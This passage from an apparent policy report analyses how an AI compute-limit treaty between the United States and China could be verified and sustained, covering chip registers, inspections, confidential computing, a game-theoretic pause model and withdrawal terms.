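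The draft measures training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need no approval. The ban is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the limit.

Five checks would support this limit:

| Check | What it would establish | What it could expose | Readiness |
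|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring and counting chips | How much computing each country could do | The size and location of its data centres | The methods exist, but no shared register does |
| Inspecting data centres | That the declared chips are where the register puts them | Site layouts, and any sensitive work nearby | Possible now, if governments grant access |
| Confirming what the chips do | That no run broke the limit | Training code, data and models | Inspectors could start now, but checks that protect secrets need development |
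| National technical means | Whether large undeclared sites exist | The watching state's methods, if it publishes its evidence | Exists |
| Protected whistleblowers | Leads on secret projects | Unrelated state and company secrets | Quick to set up, but protection is hard to guarantee |

### Counting chips and visiting data centres

Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to register every chip cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. The register would list the type, number, location and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

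The figure of 16 comes from the training limits. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore do some training that requires approval, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

Older chips matter too, although new ones will soon outnumber them. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unregistered chips, so even a small share of a very large stock could be too many. Monitoring of new chips would run from the factory to installation. This is feasible because few companies can make them, but the most important, TSMC, is in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The draft's solution follows the model of nuclear inspections in Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation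 Treaty but admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States.

Inspectors would then compare the register with what is in the racks. Much of this is familiar from arms control. The START I treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange the locations of their strategic weapons, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years. An AI data centre is harder to open to inspectors if it shares a building with military computers, so under the draft, governments would keep AI chips apart from most other equipment. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments start separating AI facilities from sensitive equipment now. This seems sensible, since it makes later inspections less intrusive and doesn't require anyone to trust a rival in the meantime.

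### Confirming what the chips are doing

A rack of chips looks much the same from outside whether it is training a banned model or answering customers' questions. The MIRI draft would initially use human inspectors to tell the difference. Before a run that needs approval, the developer would have to show its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China would be at the site and would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. The run could begin only after inspectors from both countries had approved it in writing.

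The inspectors could not take any data away, but they could remember what they had read. An American company would be showing its training code to a Chinese official, and a Chinese company would face the same problem in reverse.

Harack and colleagues describe a way to check the computation without showing it to the other side:

1. Hardware that both countries have inspected produces a cryptographic commitment for each piece of work. This is a short string of characters that fixes what the data were without revealing them.
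2. The operator later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre, which the two countries have built together and both monitor.
3. Software there confirms that the data match the commitments.
4. The other country's tests run on the data, and only the result leaves the building.

An inspector could learn, without seeing any code, that a run stayed under 10²⁴ FLOP and used approved methods. The software might not have to test every record. Suppose a month's work produces 100,000 records, and a banned run would account for 1,000 of them. If the tests can recognise a record from a banned run, checking 300 records at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

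Some leading AI chips already support confidential computing, which lets them run calculations on data that outsiders cannot read. These chips could produce the commitments, but researchers do not yet know how well confidential computing would resist the most capable state hackers. Another option is to put separate monitoring devices in the network equipment around the chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy such devices in as little as several months, though their cost at scale is unknown. The devices would not need the most advanced factories, so the two countries could make them together.

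New monitoring features inside AI chips would take longer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for development, plus more time to produce new chips or modify old ones. A government would also have to believe that the features did nothing besides monitoring, and nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

The neutral data centre does not exist either. It would hold some of both countries' most valuable secrets, and each country's intelligence service would want to get in. Harack and colleagues hope that experts from both sides could check the same hardware and code and satisfy themselves that the centre was secure. If they succeeded, the agreement would require much less trust between the two governments, though both would still rely heavily on the security of a single building.

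### Satellites, intelligence and whistleblowers

A register is useful only if it is complete. Satellite images, heat, electricity use and purchasing records can reveal a large data centre that its government has not declared. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find sites with around 10,000, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 chips would reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, so satellite images alone would not be enough to verify this limit. They also cannot show what a known data centre is computing.

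Intelligence also has to persuade other people. The public could not examine the American evidence about the 9M729 missile, and Russia disputed it. Evidence about a secret data centre would probably be disputed too.

Inspectors could learn a project's purpose from the people who work on it. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the most advanced AI research, few enough to interview many of them. The draft would add protected reporting channels and incentives for whistleblowers. Harack and colleagues agree that governments could set up checks based on personnel fairly quickly, but consider them too unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

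The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason for caution about relying on whistleblowers, because it ran for 14 years before its first major defection. A government running a secret project also controls the police and courts that are supposed to protect whoever reports it. Protection might require letting the person and their family leave the country, which few governments would promise in advance.

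The checks don't settle who acts on a violation. The MIRI draft gives overall control to an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, whose members must agree before it takes any new action. If that rule covers challenge inspections, which the council also approves, either government could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Iran deal, by contrast, five of the eight parties could override Iran's objections. The draft allows sanctions and, in serious cases, other measures to disrupt a forbidden project. If China or the United States broke the agreement, the most realistic penalty may be that the other country would resume its own development.

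### How long a pause could last

Whether that threat deters cheating depends on how much time the other country has to carry it out. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how this response window changes during a pause, using Plan A as an example. Plan A is a proposal from the AI Futures Project, an organisation that forecasts AI development. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause development in 2035, when AI matched the best human experts, and restart it in 2040. Each would declare its compute and train models only in data centres that inspectors audited.

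Gan's model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for picking up ideas from the leader. If the leader stops and the follower continues, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

If both countries pause while still buying chips, the gap in capability stays the same, but a secret project that starts later has more compute from its first day. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so after 24 months each country has 16 times as much. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the follower's own research becomes four times as fast. Its catch-up time falls to 5.74 months, a drop of about half rather than three-quarters, because extra chips do not speed up diffusion.

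Gan then gives each country a payoff for each outcome:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out, and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both comply, before paying for monitoring | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out | 0.6 |

If monitors detect a breakout in time, the other country resumes development and both countries get a payoff of 1.0. The threat to resume is credible because the other country does better by racing than by waiting.

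Let w be the response window in months and m the rate at which monitoring detects a breakout, in detections per month. The probability that a breakout goes undetected for the whole window is e^(−mw), so the expected payoff from cheating is

1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw)

Complying is at least as good when this is no more than 2.5, which requires

m ≥ 0.383 / w

This is the inspection game again with a deadline. When the window halves, the monitors have to detect cheating at twice the rate.

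Each country must also gain at least as much from cooperating as it loses to monitoring. Gan assumes that monitoring at rate m reduces each country's payoff by 27m. Since a country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, it will accept a rate of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time, months | Detection rate needed | Cost to each country | Less than the gain of 1.5? |
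|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 | No |

Catch-up time falls below the 6.89-month minimum for cooperation at month 18.9. Monitors could still deter cheating after that, but they would cost each country more than the agreement was worth to it. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation possible until month 31.8. Doubling it raises the minimum catch-up time to 13.79 months, which is longer than the 12 months available on the first day, so the two countries would never begin cooperating.

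Deterring a breakout takes much less monitoring than ruling one out. At the start of the pause, the monitoring needed for deterrence would have only a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time. That is enough to make cheating a losing choice on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to 10 per cent would require a detection rate of 0.192, at a cost of about 5.2 to each country. In this example, neither country would accept that cost even on the first day, when the window is longest.

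### Which of Gan's assumptions matter most

Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says that the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. They depend most on these assumptions:

1. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost, and has no evidence for how much either government values survival or control.
2. Compute doubles every six months throughout the pause. If it doubles every three, cooperation ends at month 10.9. An agreement that also slowed chip production would presumably last longer.
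3. A country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes it. In the model, a leader that simply waited until the end of a 36-month pause would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A breakout is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.
4. The leader would need 12 months to gain a decisive advantage by cheating, however many chips it had bought. If its growing compute shortens that time too, cooperation ends at month 12.4.
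5. The follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion. If it instead had as much compute as the leader and relied on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and cooperation could not begin at the basic monitoring cost.
6. Every reported breakout is real, and monitoring costs only resources. False accusations and exposed secrets are outside the model.

The six-month gap seems reasonable for the United States and China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead at about seven months.

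Cooperation also depends on how dangerous the governments believe a race to be, and both higher and lower estimates can undermine it. The payoffs above assume that a race has a 40 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. In the scenario Gan uses for the rest of the model, the chance is 80 per cent, so a country that caught its rival cheating would rather wait than join the race. Its threat to resume is therefore not credible until safety research has made a race less deadly, and cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a milder scenario, where the chance is 28 per cent, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth too little to either country to justify monitoring beyond the first few days.

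The model's general conclusion is more reliable than any of its dates. As chips accumulate, the time to respond to cheating can shrink even if the capability gap between two countries stays the same. Negotiators who looked only at the gap between American and Chinese models would miss this.

In Gan's model, the two countries could make cooperation last longer. If both verifiably carried out the same safety research during the pause, cooperation would be worth more and could last until month 25.5. It would also help to prepare in advance to restart development if the other country broke the agreement, since a two-month delay in restarting shortens the time cooperation can last from 18.9 months to 10.9. Plan A's pause would last 60 months, so it would probably need cheap monitoring and several such measures. Even when cooperation is possible in the model, a race remains a stable outcome, because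 a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing.

### Measuring compute instead of danger

Fujimoto and Benz see an important difference between AI and the missiles of the INF Treaty. INF inspectors could measure the neutrons from a missile's warheads, and any trained expert could check the result against an objective standard. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will do harm. Researchers are trying to understand how models work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

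Defenders of a compute limit can reply that inspectors would have to count chips and operations, which are measurable, rather than measure danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They compare their limit to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. This is a good reply on verification, but anyone who makes it concedes that both countries could obey the rule perfectly and still build something dangerous.

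Better algorithms make unmonitored training of capable models more likely every year. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three annually. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and the draft agreement does not monitor runs that small. Progress can also come suddenly, as when the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven.

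The treaty could lower its limits as algorithms improved. Under the draft, the head of its technical body could do so immediately for 30 days, after which the Executive Council would have to agree. But with lower limits, inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters, which are harder to find. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into better training methods, although they admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". To enforce that ban, inspectors would have to watch people as well as count chips, relying on interviews, informants and intelligence. A government could easily misuse those powers against its own citizens. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they think uncontrolled superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

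How serious the problem is depends largely on how long the agreement lasts. Over the 18.9 months in Gan's example, the necessary compute would fall by a factor of five to six, and negotiators could allow for that when they set the first limit. For a halt that lasts decades, this problem seems to be the plan's greatest weakness.

### Secrets that better technology would not protect

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security applies to every check that needs access to a site. The neutral data centre is meant to reduce this trade-off by keeping each side's code and data hidden from the other.

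Scher and colleagues want countries to gather their chips in declared sites, partly because such sites are easier to watch and easier to disable if a government tries to build superintelligence. But a register of these sites would also show a rival's military where to strike. A government that expects an attack might be reluctant to declare its chips, as Iran was to account for its uranium after the bombing of 2025. Military data centres are the hardest case. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres built in containers, which inspectors could verify before the armed forces moved them to undisclosed locations. Monitoring would continue after the move.

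Gan's model leaves out the risk of losing secrets through monitoring. If a government feared this as much as it disliked paying for inspectors, the effect would be like raising the price of monitoring, and the agreement would end sooner or never start.

### Why the leading country's promises are hard to believe

So far the worry has mostly been that the follower might cheat. China would also have reason to worry, since the United States would stay ahead throughout the pause and might use its lead afterwards. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies the closely related problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A rival that feared such a threat enough might start a war to prevent it.

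Ordinary promises by the United States are weak evidence of how it will act later. It might become so powerful that breaking a promise would have trivial consequences, and its intentions might change under a new president or because dominance itself is tempting. Changing leaders are a familiar problem, but this agreement could also put a later leader in a much stronger position than the one who signed it.

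Making a sacrifice in advance doesn't necessarily reassure a rival. Suppose that avoiding a war is worth 20 to a restrained government and 100 to an aggressive one that plans to exploit its lead later. If a reassuring gesture means giving up 10, both will make it, so the rival can't tell which kind of government it faces. A government could instead place assets in escrow that it would lose if it broke its word. That would change its incentives, but only if the assets were worth more to it than domination, which it might value enormously.

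The United States could also try to make aggression impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. China would have to verify that the models it knew about would refuse and that no others existed. Ruling out other models would require much the same tracking of compute as verifying a limit on training.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which a rival is unsure whether AI could bring such dominance or whether the United States would want it. In those cases, several imperfect measures together might keep the rival from becoming afraid enough to attack. They leave aside the option of not building the most powerful systems. A verified limit on development would be easier to believe in one respect, since inspectors can check that a country has not trained a model but cannot check what a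 future president will do with one. However, the limit would have to restrict the leading country as strictly as the one behind, and it would protect the country behind only while it lasted.

### Agreed terms for ending the limit

Most arms control treaties allow a party to leave, but they rarely define what would count as success. Finke surveyed the nuclear, naval, biological and environmental agreements most comparable to an AI limit and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. An AI agreement probably needs such conditions, because it would hold back useful as well as dangerous technology, and governments will want to know when they can have the useful technology.

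Good conditions for lifting the limit are hard to write. A fixed date is easy to check, but it may have no connection to whether AI has become safer. Scher and colleagues would wait for a field of alignment research with years of demonstrated success, and for expert consensus on how to make superintelligence safe. Those conditions relate more directly to safety, but governments could argue for years over whether researchers had met them, and companies with money at stake would join in. A long period without accidents is simpler to check. But a lack of accidents with limited systems is weak evidence that more powerful ones would be safe, and somebody who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose.

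Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This postpones the hardest decision until more evidence is available, but because both governments would know the date in advance, either could spend the fifth year preparing to race.

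A party could also leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long. A longer notice period might leave members unable to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. Four months is shorter than the six required by the INF Treaty but longer than the three required by New START and the Biological Weapons Convention.

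A notice period cannot stop a government from leaving, but it can make an open exit much less dangerous than a secret one. At month 24 of Gan's pause, a follower that secretly resumed development would catch up in 5.74 months, and the leader might not notice until most of that time had gone. If the follower announced its exit and honoured the four-month notice period, it could not start until month 28. Its catch-up time would have fallen to about five months by then, so the leader would have about nine months' warning. The parties would still have to trust each other not to start early, or trust their inspectors to make sure that nobody did.
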